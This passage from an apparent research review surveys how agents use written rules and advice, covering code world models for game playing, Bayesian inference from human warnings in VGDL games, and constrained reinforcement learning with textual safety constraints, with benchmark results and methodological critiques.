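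A model may remember the rules even if it can't answer questions about them. On multiple-choice questions about what to do in a given situation, the models averaged 58.2% with the manual and 22.0% without it, barely above the 21.3% expected from guessing. Parekh and colleagues suggest that seeing the bomb helps a model recall the right action. They propose randomising the rules so that memory would no longer help.

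### Rules that models have not seen

Researchers can rule out memorization by inventing a game's rules, and those who use language models to turn rules into programs also use newly invented games for this reason. However, somebody then has to write the new rules, whereas the main attraction of existing manuals is that they are already written.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces puzzles in which a model draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions, and the model normally has to discover them by trying paths and seeing which ones the game rejects. Each level's score is based on the squared ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the model used, so a model that solves a level with twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit.

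Without the rules, the best of 18 models solved only 24% of the levels in 17 private games. The researchers also gave models a written description of the rules for eight public games. With this description, Opus-5 needed almost no trial and error, and its score on the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8. It solved all five in every run.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, evidently because it had trouble planning a valid path even when it knew the rules. Opus-5's scores could still partly reflect memory, because four of the eight public games combine documented rules from a commercial game, *The Witness*. But if Opus-5 already knew some of the rules, the experiment would underestimate the benefit of being told them.

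Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, tested invented rules on more practical tasks. They built 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, each with a rule that a model could not infer from common sense, such as an unusual order for stacking objects. Every task has three versions with different rules, so a model that always behaves the same way can satisfy at most one of them. Models that were not given the rule succeeded at most 8% of the time.

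With written rules, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of the computer tasks and 26% of the robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76% and 24%, respectively. On the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three versions only 38% of the time. This is weak evidence that it fell back on habit, because even if its successes were independent, a 76% success rate on each version would give only 44% (0.76³) for all three.

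These rules mostly specify how to do a task, so they are closer to instructions than to descriptions of the dynamics. Still, the robot results show that an agent can understand a rule without being able to act on it. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the corresponding tasks.

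## Turning written rules into programs for planning

When an agent understands a rule but can't act on it, one way to help is to use the language model only to translate the rules into a program that simulates the environment, known as a code world model. A search algorithm then uses the program to choose the actions.

A language model could also act as the simulator by predicting each next state itself. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared this approach with using a program in a small simulated project, where the score after 12 steps rises with the work shipped and falls with bugs and technical debt. Planning with the program took 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true environment. Planning with a language model's predictions took 86 seconds and scored 0, below the 3.8 scored by random actions. The comparison isn't quite even, because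 the planner looked three steps ahead with the program and only two with the slower language model.

### Early code world models

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that acts in its environment and has a language model write a Python program to explain what happened. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find some way to earn a reward. This gives the agent something to try next. In grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. However, optimism has the same drawback as in R-max, an exploration method that treats anything untried as good. If the program wrongly predicts a reward on the far side of a hazard, the agent will try to cross the hazard to reach it.

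*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* relied more on written descriptions. For each of 18 environments, a language model received a description adapted from the software's documentation, along with recordings of play. There were usually ten recordings of at most 100 steps, half of them random and half somewhat better. The model then wrote a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. The program's accuracy is

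A = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ + rᵢ + dᵢ)/3,

where N is the number of recorded transitions. For transition i, sᵢ is 1 if the program predicts the next state correctly and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ and dᵢ do the same for the reward and the end signal.

GIF-MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a better program instead of a better move. At each branch, the language model writes new lines, improves code that made a wrong prediction, or fixes code that crashed. The search then explores branches more often if their programs predict more accurately.

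With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs for environments with discrete actions were 91% accurate on average. A planner using them achieved 81% of the improvement over random play that it would achieve with the true environment. With continuous actions, as in simulated robots, these figures fell to 40% and 26%. Even a fairly accurate program could lead to poor plans. In the simplified RTFM, the planner achieved only 31% of the possible improvement with a 71% accurate program, but all of it with a 100% accurate one. Many programs failed to predict the rare states that end an episode, especially those that end it in success, and a planner can't pursue a reward or avoid a fatal ending that its model leaves out.

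### From written rules to a player

At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the approach to two-player games, including games with dice or hidden cards. Their agent prepares for a new game as follows:

1. It plays five games at random and records the states, legal moves, observations and rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the written rules, examples from the recordings and a list of functions to write. These return the legal moves, the state after a move, the rewards, what each player can see, and whose turn it is or whether the game is over.
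3. A script turns each recorded transition into unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the program gives the recorded result.
4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and repairs the program. This continues until every test passes or Gemini has used 500 calls.
5. The agent plays by Monte Carlo tree search, running 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

During repairs, the system keeps several versions of the program. It chooses which to repair next partly at random, favouring versions that pass many tests or have had few repairs, so one bad edit doesn't make the whole attempt fail.

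A program that simulates a game with dice or cards is normally hard to test, because the same move can have several correct results. Lehrach and colleagues treat chance as an extra player whose moves are dice rolls or card deals. A test can then specify the roll or deal, so that only one result is correct.

Tic-tac-toe gives a simple example of the translation. Under the rules that Gemini received, a player wins by being the first to fill a whole row, column or diagonal with their own marks. With shorter names and a different order, Gemini's code for this rule is:

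```python
LINES = [(0, 3, 6), (1, 4, 7), (2, 5, 8),  # columns
         (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5), (6, 7, 8),  # rows
         (2, 4, 6), (0, 4, 8)]             # diagonals

def winner(board):
    for a, b, c in LINES:
        if board[a] and board[a] == board[b] == board[c]:
            return board[a]
    return None
```

The numbers stand for the nine squares, counted from 0 at the top left. If Gemini had left out (2, 4, 6), the program would continue the game after a win on that diagonal. Testing it against a recording of such a win would expose the mistake, because the recorded game ends there.

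Five random games might not include one, though, or even a draw. Two random players draw 8 games in 63, so the chance that none of five games is a draw is (55/63)⁵, or about 51%. In that case, no test checks how the program handles a full board, and the program will be right only if Gemini translated the written rule correctly. The written rules can therefore cover situations that random play never reached, while testing against the recordings catches some of the mistakes in translation.

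### Ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested six known games and four they invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen code for them. One new game is tic-tac-toe on a 6 by 6 board with four in a row to win, and another is a 5 by 5 version of chess with generals, infantry and cavalry. In the third, Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a 4 by 4 grid, and each knows only which quarter of the grid the other is in. The fourth, Hand of War, is a card game in which players choose a card from a hand of three and the higher card wins.

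The agent's opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves after receiving the same rules and recordings, and a tree search that used the game's true code. The table combines 100 games in which the agent moved first and 100 in which it moved second. It lists the agent's wins, losses and draws, or its average points in games where the size of a win varies.

| Game | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Games Gemini forfeited | Against search with true rules |
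|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Large tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Small chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of War (new) | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |
| Leduc poker | +0.8 points | 0 | −0.2 points |
| Bargaining | 8.9 points to 4.0 | 1 | 7.8 points to 5.4 |
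| Gin rummy | +122 points | 199 | −116 points |

The paper reports that the agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. But in backgammon, small chess and gin rummy, it won almost entirely because Gemini forfeited by failing to give a legal move in time. Neither player received a list of legal moves, but an agent with a correct program can generate its own. This is an advantage for an agent that has to obey rules, but it is weak evidence of who plans better. Connect Four and large tic-tac-toe are better evidence, since Gemini made legal moves and still lost. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the Connect Four result, 29 to 1, with all its experiments costing about $2, but it also found that a program can pass its tests and still lose.

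Lehrach and colleagues also write that their agent and the search with true rules were about equally good in the games without hidden information. In backgammon, however, the agent lost 185 of 200 games. Its program predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, so errors in the program seem unlikely to explain the losses unless they affected a particularly important part of the rules. In large tic-tac-toe, the agent did better than the search with true rules, but only the agent had help from a scoring function that Gemini wrote to judge unfinished positions.

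### Hidden cards and gin rummy

When a game hides information, the search also needs a guess at what the player can't see. Gemini therefore writes a function that proposes a history of the game, including the hidden moves. A test replays this history in the program and checks that it produces the observations the player received. This rules out impossible histories but doesn't ensure that the function proposes likely histories more often than unlikely ones.

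These guesses may explain the agent's poor results in Hand of War. The program predicted 98% of test transitions correctly, yet the agent won only 66 of 200 games and lost 119 against an opponent that played at random. With a different method of guessing the hidden cards, the agent won 122 and lost 52.

In the main experiments, the recordings showed all the hidden cards after play, which requires someone with access to those cards. When Lehrach and colleagues removed the hidden cards from the recordings, the agent still won 140 of 200 games of Quadranto against Gemini and won more games of Hand of War than it lost.

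The method failed to produce an accurate program for gin rummy, even with the hidden cards revealed. The paper's text reports transition accuracy of 84% on the recordings and 79% on new games. The table it refers to gives 78% and 75%, and another table gives 89% and 82% for the alternative method of guessing hidden cards. Whichever figures are right, the program got between 18% and 25% of new transitions wrong after using all 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the errors to the scoring, which takes several steps. A player ends the round by knocking, both players lay out their sets and runs, the opponent may add cards to the knocker's, and the program must then compare the remaining cards and apply any bonuses.

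The agent's average of +122 points against Gemini is therefore misleading, because the agent won when Gemini broke the rules first. A forfeit evidently loses a player 123 points, since the average against each opponent equals 123 times the difference in forfeit rates. The agent itself forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the true rules.

Searching before every move is slow, so Lehrach and colleagues also trained policies inside the programs for 10 million simulated steps each, which required no extra moves in the real games. In Connect Four, the resulting policy won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when it moved first but only 2 of 100 when it moved second. The policy had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, so it may never have learned to deal with a competent attack.

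### Smaller models

A large model may need many attempts to write a working program. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to succeed on the first attempt. They trained it on the rules of 23 games and correct programs for them, then rewarded it for writing programs that passed automatic checks. They tested it on seven other games.

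The checks test whether the code has the required functions, runs through 100 random games without crashing or contradicting itself, follows the rules and handles hidden information consistently. To test whether the code follows the rules, a larger language model reads them and writes about five short scenarios per game, such as a winning move or an illegal one.

Training raised the small model's overall score from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Most of the points came from code that ran properly. On the rule scenarios, the small model improved only from 8.5% to 14.4%, while GPT-4o scored 33.8%. Neither model passed any gin rummy scenarios. A program that runs but simulates the wrong game could be more dangerous than one that crashes, because a planner can use it without any sign of error. Serapio and colleagues did not test how well a planner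 would play using these programs.

### Atari games

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to four Atari games in which the screen doesn't show everything that affects what happens next. The written description is a short "skill file". For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, ropes and skulls, the file lists the controls, describes the layout of the walls and includes the warning that "touching a skull kills and restarts". A language model receives this file with recorded transitions and writes the whole simulator in one attempt. Most recorded transitions show ordinary movement, so the researchers selected those in which something appeared, disappeared or touched something else.

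Two models wrote more accurate programs with the skill file. On recordings of random play that the model hadn't seen, a program written by Qwen3-Coder predicted the player's exact position one step later 46% of the time with the file and 24% without it. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the figures were 35% and 14%. The file made little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 31% and 30%.

To play, another language model receives the program's prediction for each action and picks an action. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program correctly predicted the player's position after 48.7% of the chosen actions, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs. Yet the agent reached five of eight subgoals with either method, as it did when the language model made its own predictions and when it could preview actions in the real game. With Claude 4 Sonnet choosing the actions,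 previews from the real game led to all eight subgoals, while the three sources of learned predictions still led to five. This suggests that better predictions would help a good enough planner, although each result comes from a single run.

These accuracy figures measure only how well the program predicts the player's position, not the skull's, which matters more for staying alive. The program always predicts the same outcome from the same state, but the skull moves unpredictably, so an action that looks safe in the preview can be fatal. When the player died or made no progress for 12 steps, the researchers restored the game to its last checkpoint, which can't be done with a robot.

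Coding agents now also build worlds that look realistic. *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes a system in which code tracks the state and a video model renders it.

### Reading and correcting the program

If a world model is written as a program, a person can find the line about slippery floors and change it, whereas a neural world model spreads that information over a huge number of weights. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that use text, describes such programs as ones people can inspect, replay and verify.

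In the bargaining game, two players divide a set of items, and neither knows how much the other values them. Gemini wrote one version of the game's code without access to the hidden information. Its function for guessing the opponent's values always returns 3, 3 and 4, with a comment that this makes the results reproducible. The players' values actually vary from game to game, but the tests on the recordings didn't catch the mistake, because any guess is consistent with what the player saw. Someone who knows the game and can read Python could find and fix it quickly.

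The same program ends the game after ten offers and gives neither player any points. This limit isn't in the written rules, which are general negotiating advice, such as being patient. Gemini presumably inferred it from the recordings. A reader who compared the program only with the written rules might think the limit is an error.

Most people can't read Python, and even programmers can miss mistakes in long programs. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes an intermediate step. A language model would translate the user's words into a restricted description language designed for one kind of environment. The user would inspect and correct this description before a compiler turned it into a simulator.

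One such language is Ludii, for board games and similar games. Its rule for winning tic-tac-toe is `(if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win))`. This is much easier to check than a list of the eight winning lines, and if the language model had written 4 instead of 3, a player could probably spot the mistake. People have written more than 1,400 official game descriptions in Ludii, and some of the contributors had little or no programming experience.

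A short description is easier to read partly because it leaves things out. In Ludii, players take turns unless the description specifies otherwise, so a user who doesn't know this default could approve a description of the wrong game. Someone also has to design the language and build its compiler, which is worthwhile only for a large family of similar environments. Soemers and colleagues only propose this approach and did not measure how many translation errors users would catch.

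A readable program also has to change when its environment does. If someone waxes the floor, a person or a language model must edit the code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* suggests splitting programs into small functions that a language model can rewrite separately, or making changeable factors inputs to the program. The slipperiness of the floor could be one such input.

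### Where the recordings come from

For each game, Lehrach and colleagues supplied the rules, a notation for moves and a working copy of the game, from which they recorded five random games. That is very little real experience compared with the at least 312,500 games that LED-WM, the world model Nguyen and Lee trained to read manuals, played in stage two of MESSENGER. But LED-WM learned to handle a whole family of games, while each program Gemini wrote simulates only one. Gemini had also already learned English and Python from other data.

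Random moves in a board game can at worst lose the game. A robot acting at random in a warehouse could injure someone, and it might still not learn about the main dangers. If it slips on 1% of its trips on a ramp, five recorded trips would include a slip only about 5% of the time, so the recordings would usually contain nothing to test the program's rule about slipping.

Recordings of skilled operators would have the same gap because these operators seldom have accidents. The designers could instead have a language model write the tests from the rules, as Serapio and colleagues did. This needs no real experience, but the tests could repeat a misreading of the rules. An agent could keep several candidate programs and use Bayesian inference to update its confidence in each, though it would still need some evidence to tell them apart. If a hazard is too dangerous to test, the most direct check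 is to have someone who knows about it read the lines of the program that describe it before the robot moves.

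## Combining advice with the agent's own experience

An agent that keeps several candidate programs needs evidence to choose between them, but it shouldn't have to find out for itself whether something is deadly. Advice from an earlier player can provide that evidence. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers a game's rules from such advice and from its own play. They also gave advice to human players and compared how often warned and unwarned players died, a comparison few other studies in this area have made.

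### Theory-based reinforcement learning

The agent extends theory-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the rules of its environment as a short program and plans with it. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach with an agent called EMPA. EMPA's programs are in Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a notation for simple arcade games that specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds collide, and what wins or loses the game. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to search for the program that best explains its observations, whereas language models write most code world models.

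Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games that 300 people had also played. They measured learning efficiency, which rises with the share of levels a player completes and falls with the number of steps the player takes. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. But EMPA had an advantage because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and its rule language already contained concepts such as pushing and picking up.

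EMPA takes no advice, and its exploration can be dangerous. It seeks out the events that would reveal most about the rules, which are always contacts between kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. When an unfamiliar yellow square appears, EMPA may plan a route to it just to find out what touching it does.

### Advice as evidence

Colas and colleagues kept this framework and added a term for language:

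P(T|E,L) ∝ P(E|T) × P(L|T) × P(T).

T is a candidate set of rules, written as a VGDL program. E is the agent's experience and L is the advice. The left-hand side is the posterior probability of T given E and L.

The prior, P(T), favours simple games. Any two kinds of object have a 25% chance of affecting each other, and the death of any object has a 10% chance of counting towards winning or losing.

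To compute P(E|T), the agent divides its experience into events, such as a yellow square moving or a green one disappearing. For each event, it runs 20 simulations in the candidate game, each time loading the earlier state and repeating the action it took. If the same event follows in 15 of them, its estimated probability is 0.75. The agent multiplies the probabilities of all the events to get P(E|T).

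P(L|T) is the probability that someone who believed T would give this advice. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, receives a description of T in English and instructions to write a message for a future player. The agent then uses the probability the model assigns to the exact message the agent received, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Any particular wording is very improbable, but this doesn't matter because the agent only compares the probability between candidates for T.

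*Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (2025) also combines hints with experience in a Bayesian model, for a simpler problem of repeated choices. It represents each hint as a logical constraint. In Colas and colleagues' method, advice makes some rules more probable than others, so enough contrary experience can outweigh it.

### A warning about yellow

Suppose an agent has seen yellow squares jitter but has never touched one, and then reads "yellow kills you". Two candidate sets of rules could be identical except that touching yellow kills the player in the first and does nothing in the second.

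Before the message, the prior gives a 75% chance that yellow and the player don't interact. It divides the other 25% equally among nine kinds of interaction, so killing gets 0.25/9, or about 2.8%. The odds are therefore 27 to 1 that yellow is harmless rather than deadly.

The agent's experience doesn't change these odds, because both candidates predict the jittering equally well. With invented numbers, suppose the language model gives the message a probability of 10⁻⁴ if yellow kills and 10⁻⁷ if it is harmless. Multiplying by the prior gives

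- yellow kills: 0.028 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁶
- yellow is harmless: 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁸

If these are the only two candidates, the probability that yellow kills is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ divided by the sum, or about 97%, up from 3.6% before the message. The agent could also have found out by touching yellow once, but if the warning is true, it would have lost a life.

A real game has far more than two candidate rule sets. With five kinds of object, there are over 10²⁰, so the agent keeps just 20 and revises them as it plays. At each revision, it copies the probable candidates, drops improbable ones and proposes changes to one rule at a time. It always accepts a change that makes a candidate more probable, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the two-candidate example, the agent would always accept a change from "harmless" to "kills",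 and would accept the reverse about 3% of the time.

Random changes would rarely produce the rule that the advice describes. Colas and colleagues therefore have the language model read the message and answer multiple-choice questions, such as what happens to the player when it touches yellow, with "I don't know" as an option. These answers get half the weight in choosing a new rule. The other half goes to the agent's usual way of proposing rules, which also takes its observations into account.

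### Planning with the most probable rules

The agent plans with its single most probable candidate. It first picks a goal, which is always a collision that it can bring about between two objects. A collision that helps win the game is worth 10 points, one that collects a resource is worth 2, and so on. The agent adds up to 1 point for what it could learn, calculated as

1 − (number of candidates that agree with the most common prediction) / (total number of candidates).

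If 12 of the 20 candidates predict that touching yellow kills the agent and 8 predict that nothing happens, touching it is worth 1 − 12/20 = 0.4 points for exploration. If all 20 predict death, touching it is worth nothing for exploration, so a convincing warning removes the agent's reason to investigate.

The agent then searches for a sequence of ten actions that leads towards the goal, adding 100 points for a simulated win and subtracting 100 for a loss. To catch deaths the plan missed, it also simulates the next three steps ten times and plans again if the results look worse than expected. This check helps when an enemy moves unpredictably, but it can't reveal a danger missing from the most probable candidate, because it uses the same rules as the plan.

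### Ten games and 120 players

Colas and colleagues designed ten VGDL games with four levels each. Players saw only coloured squares and had to work out the rules. In *jaws* they had to survive among hazards, in *aliens* they shot at attackers, and in *relational* they pushed objects together to create new kinds of object.

The researchers recruited 122 people and kept 120, in three groups of 40. One group learned from experience alone. The second also received advice from a person in the first group, and the third from the computational model, which had learned the game by itself. Each person played five of the ten games, so every game had about 20 players per group. The model played each game 20 times per condition, with the same messages.

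The paper is inconsistent about how many lives players had. The description of the experiment and the instructions to participants both give 15 per game, but the diagram of the design gives 10, and the results cover performance within 10 lives. Most likely, players had 15 lives and the analysis used the first 10.

Writing the advice took little effort. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each message and could earn a bonus if their reader did well. One participant wrote about the game *beesAndBirds*, "Avoid touching the moving yellow square because they can kill you."

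### Attempts and deaths

Both people and the model learned quickly even without advice. Within ten lives, the median participant solved nine of the ten games and the model solved all ten. Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts by 44% for people (from 4 to 2.25) and by 50% for the model (from 2.5 to 1.25), but this was a saving of fewer than two attempts per game in each case. The games had few hazards so rare that they take hundreds of trials to find, so advice could not have saved many more attempts.

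Warnings also reduced deaths. In four of the games (*avoidGeorge*, *relational*, *jaws* and *aliens*), people and models that had received a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often than those that hadn't. Colas and colleagues assigned messages to readers at random, so the warned players weren't simply better at the games. However, messages with warnings may also have been more helpful in other ways, since longer messages generally improved performance. The percentages may therefore overstate the effect of the warnings, and they don't cover the other six games.

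Even in these four games, between a third and nearly two thirds of the deaths remained, because a player who knows that an enemy is deadly still has to dodge it. For the same reason, people gained little from advice in games that required fast reactions and precise control, such as *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*.

Advice sped up useful discoveries too. Players of *relational* who had read about creating new objects found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Of the messages, 88% described how the game worked, 74% mentioned how to lose and 64% mentioned how to win. Detailed information about how to win was especially helpful. Messages that helped people also tended to help the model, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.24.

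### A false warning

About 11% of the messages contained errors. One message about *avoidGeorge* falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it didn't touch a green block in their first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average.

This is a single message, but the model's behaviour is what one would expect from its design. Once nearly all the candidates contain the false rule, touching green has almost no exploration value, and the planner predicts that the agent would lose a life by doing it. The agent therefore avoids green, like the robot with a false warning about a ramp, and P(E|T) for the false rule never falls.

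### Advice between people and models

To write advice, the agent gives its most probable rules to the same language model and has it generate the message. One result for *beesAndBirds* read, in part, "you'll die if you touch yellow or orange". Colas and colleagues compared the benefits using a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a player solves more levels in fewer lives:

| Learner | Gain from human advice | Gain from model advice |
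|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All four gains are statistically significant. People did slightly better with the model's advice than with human advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The model clearly did better with advice from another model.

One reason is that people wrote things the model couldn't translate into rules, such as "orange is like terminator" or "take time to look for safe patterns". Another is that when the advice came from a model, the same language model, with the same prompt, wrote the message and supplied P(L|T). This made the test easier because the agent's assumptions about how its adviser writes were exactly right. The gain of 0.04 is a better guide to how much the agent would learn from a human colleague.

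Removing the multiple-choice questions lowered the model's score by 0.058, leaving it 0.030 above learning from experience alone. The questions therefore seem to have provided about two thirds of the gain from model advice, which was 0.088 before rounding. An agent has to come across the right rule among all the others, as well as recognise it when it sees it.

### Deep learning and language models alone

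Colas and colleagues also tested a double DQN agent that received no advice. It failed to solve any level in any game within ten lives. When allowed up to 2,000 episodes per game, it solved *aliens* within the first 50 lives, because every alien it shot earned a point, and solved three more games within the 2,000 episodes. It still solved no levels in *relational*, *preconditions* or *avoidGeorge*, where rewards are rare. The researchers left out reinforcement learning agents that read text, arguing that such agents need thousands of episodes to learn what the words mean.

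In the other baseline, Llama-3.1-70B chose every action. It received lists of object positions and kept notes between attempts. Without advice, it never solved more than one level of a game, and it solved none in seven games. With advice, it solved the first level in only three games.

Newer language models would probably do much better than the Llama baseline. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the rules of six VGDL games in words. The larger Llama-3.1-405b won 8% of its attempts at *Aliens* and none at the other five games. Gemini-3-flash won 80% in *Aliens*, 96% in *Escape* and 76% in *Zelda*, but it never won *Boulderdash*, where the best search program won 56%. These models were given the rules, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark while carrying forward its own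 notes (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Llama baseline's poor results are therefore not good evidence that a language model needs a separate program for inferring rules. The comparison between the same agent with and without advice doesn't depend on that baseline.

### Passing advice down the generations

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied whether people could build up knowledge by passing on incomplete advice. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten VGDL games, then wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete.

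The first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. In most games, the average chain needed roughly as many lives to reach a given level as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives. Eight people with two lives each thus learned about as much as one person with sixteen, so they lost little useful knowledge in passing it on.

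It also means that the chains didn't reduce the total number of deaths needed to learn a game. They spread those deaths over eight people, so nobody lost more than two lives per game. This suggests that robot designers should count all the accidents that contributed to a description, including those that happened to the people or machines that supplied it.

The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Early messages contained the most statements about winning and losing, and players mentioned ways to lose more often than ways to win. Later generations added more general strategies. Specific facts about the dynamics and specific advice on what to do both predicted how far the next player would get, with effects of about the same size. Admissions of ignorance had no clear effect. GPT-3 sorted the sentences into these categories and agreed with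 human labels 78.5% of the time, so the comparison is fairly rough.

Colas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with chains of ten computational agents. The agents mastered two of the games in the first generation. In the others, performance improved across generations, and in some it was nearly perfect by the second generation. But in *plaqueAttack* and *relational*, a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one.

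Human chains also had setbacks, but they often recovered at once because a player who did badly usually left most of the message intact. Each computational agent instead wrote a new message from its most probable rules, so the advice it passed on left out anything it had misunderstood or never considered. Letting agents edit the message they inherit might help, but it would also preserve old mistakes.

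### What the agent needs to be given

Unlike a robot, the agent receives the exact colour and position of every object, so it doesn't have to work out what "yellow" refers to in an image. It also describes rules in VGDL, the language the games are written in, so it can always represent the true rules. A robot would encounter dynamics that VGDL can't describe, such as a ramp that becomes slippery when it rains.

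Interpreting the advice also took human work. The prompt for the multiple-choice questions includes about a page of instructions on how players express themselves. For example, if a message says to protect certain objects, the language model must answer that the player loses when they all die. A new kind of environment would need new instructions. The simulations also required a lot of computing time. One took between an hour and a day on a high-end graphics processor, while the median participant finished five games in 49 minutes.

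Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, note that EMPA was slow and that VGDL can express only rules about pairs of colliding objects. Their agent, TheoryCoder-2, has a language model write the rules in Python, which is much more flexible. A person describes the goal and supplies a few toy examples, but the agent learns the dynamics from its own actions, some of them random, so it still has to discover hazards for itself. It could perhaps use warnings as Colas and colleagues' agent does, but the vastly larger number of possible Python programs would make the inference harder.

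The agent also has no way to judge whether its adviser is reliable. In slides about the work, Colas and colleagues explain that they assume the adviser knows the true rules because it would be hard to infer what the adviser saw and how the adviser interpreted it. Human participants, however, read a notice that the advice might contain mistakes.

Allowing the agent to doubt its advice can make it less safe. Suppose the agent from the earlier example allows a 10% chance that its adviser has confused the two rules. The warning is then about 9 times as probable if yellow kills as if it is harmless, instead of 1,000 times. With prior odds of 27 to 1 against, the probability that yellow kills rises to 25%. Because the agent plans with its most probable candidate, it would treat yellow as harmless and might touch it, even though a 25% chance of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 25. A sceptical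 agent would need to weigh the consequences under all its candidates, or start from a prior that gives danger a higher probability.

The agent could also ask for help when it is uncertain. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a general rule supplied in advance, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", made learning worse. In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert about the situations where it was most uncertain learned better than one without advice. The experiments used different environments, so they don't directly compare the two kinds of advice. Colas and colleagues' agent already uses the amount of disagreement among its 20 candidates about a collision to decide what to touch. It could use the same measure to decide what to ask about first.

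## Stated hazards and human review of plans

Colas and colleagues' agent treats a warning as evidence about the rules, then decides for itself whether the danger is worth risking. People can also give an agent less discretion by telling it outright what it must not do, or by making it present a plan and wait for their comments before it acts.

### Reward within a limit

A textual constraint turns the agent's problem into a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function C and a limit h_C to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. For a constraint x, Yang and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises

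J_R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ,aₜ,x)] ≤ h_C(x),

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. For the constraint "You can get in lava, but only once", C is 1 whenever the agent steps on lava and 0 otherwise, and h_C is 1.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation would be simpler, but the designer would have to choose the penalty's size. If a key worth 3 points lies behind one tile of water, an agent with a penalty of 2 will wade in. With a very large penalty, the agent may not move at all. Many constrained methods instead maximise J_R − αJ_C and adjust α during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below, so the designer has to choose only the limit.

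But the limit applies to an average. An agent that stays off the lava in nine episodes and steps on it ten times in the tenth has an average cost of 1, which is within the limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that constraints on expected cost can't guarantee that individual actions are safe.

### HazardWorld and POLCO

Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld to test whether an agent can obey such sentences while it learns a new task. In the grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13 by 13 grid scattered with lava, water and grass, and it sees only a 7 by 7 area. In the robot version, it drives a simulated robot to a goal among obstacles, some of which move. Crowd workers wrote 984 constraints for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, and the whole dataset cost about $1,500. There are three kinds:

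- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter a type of cell, like the one about lava above.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava".
- Sequential constraints take effect after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

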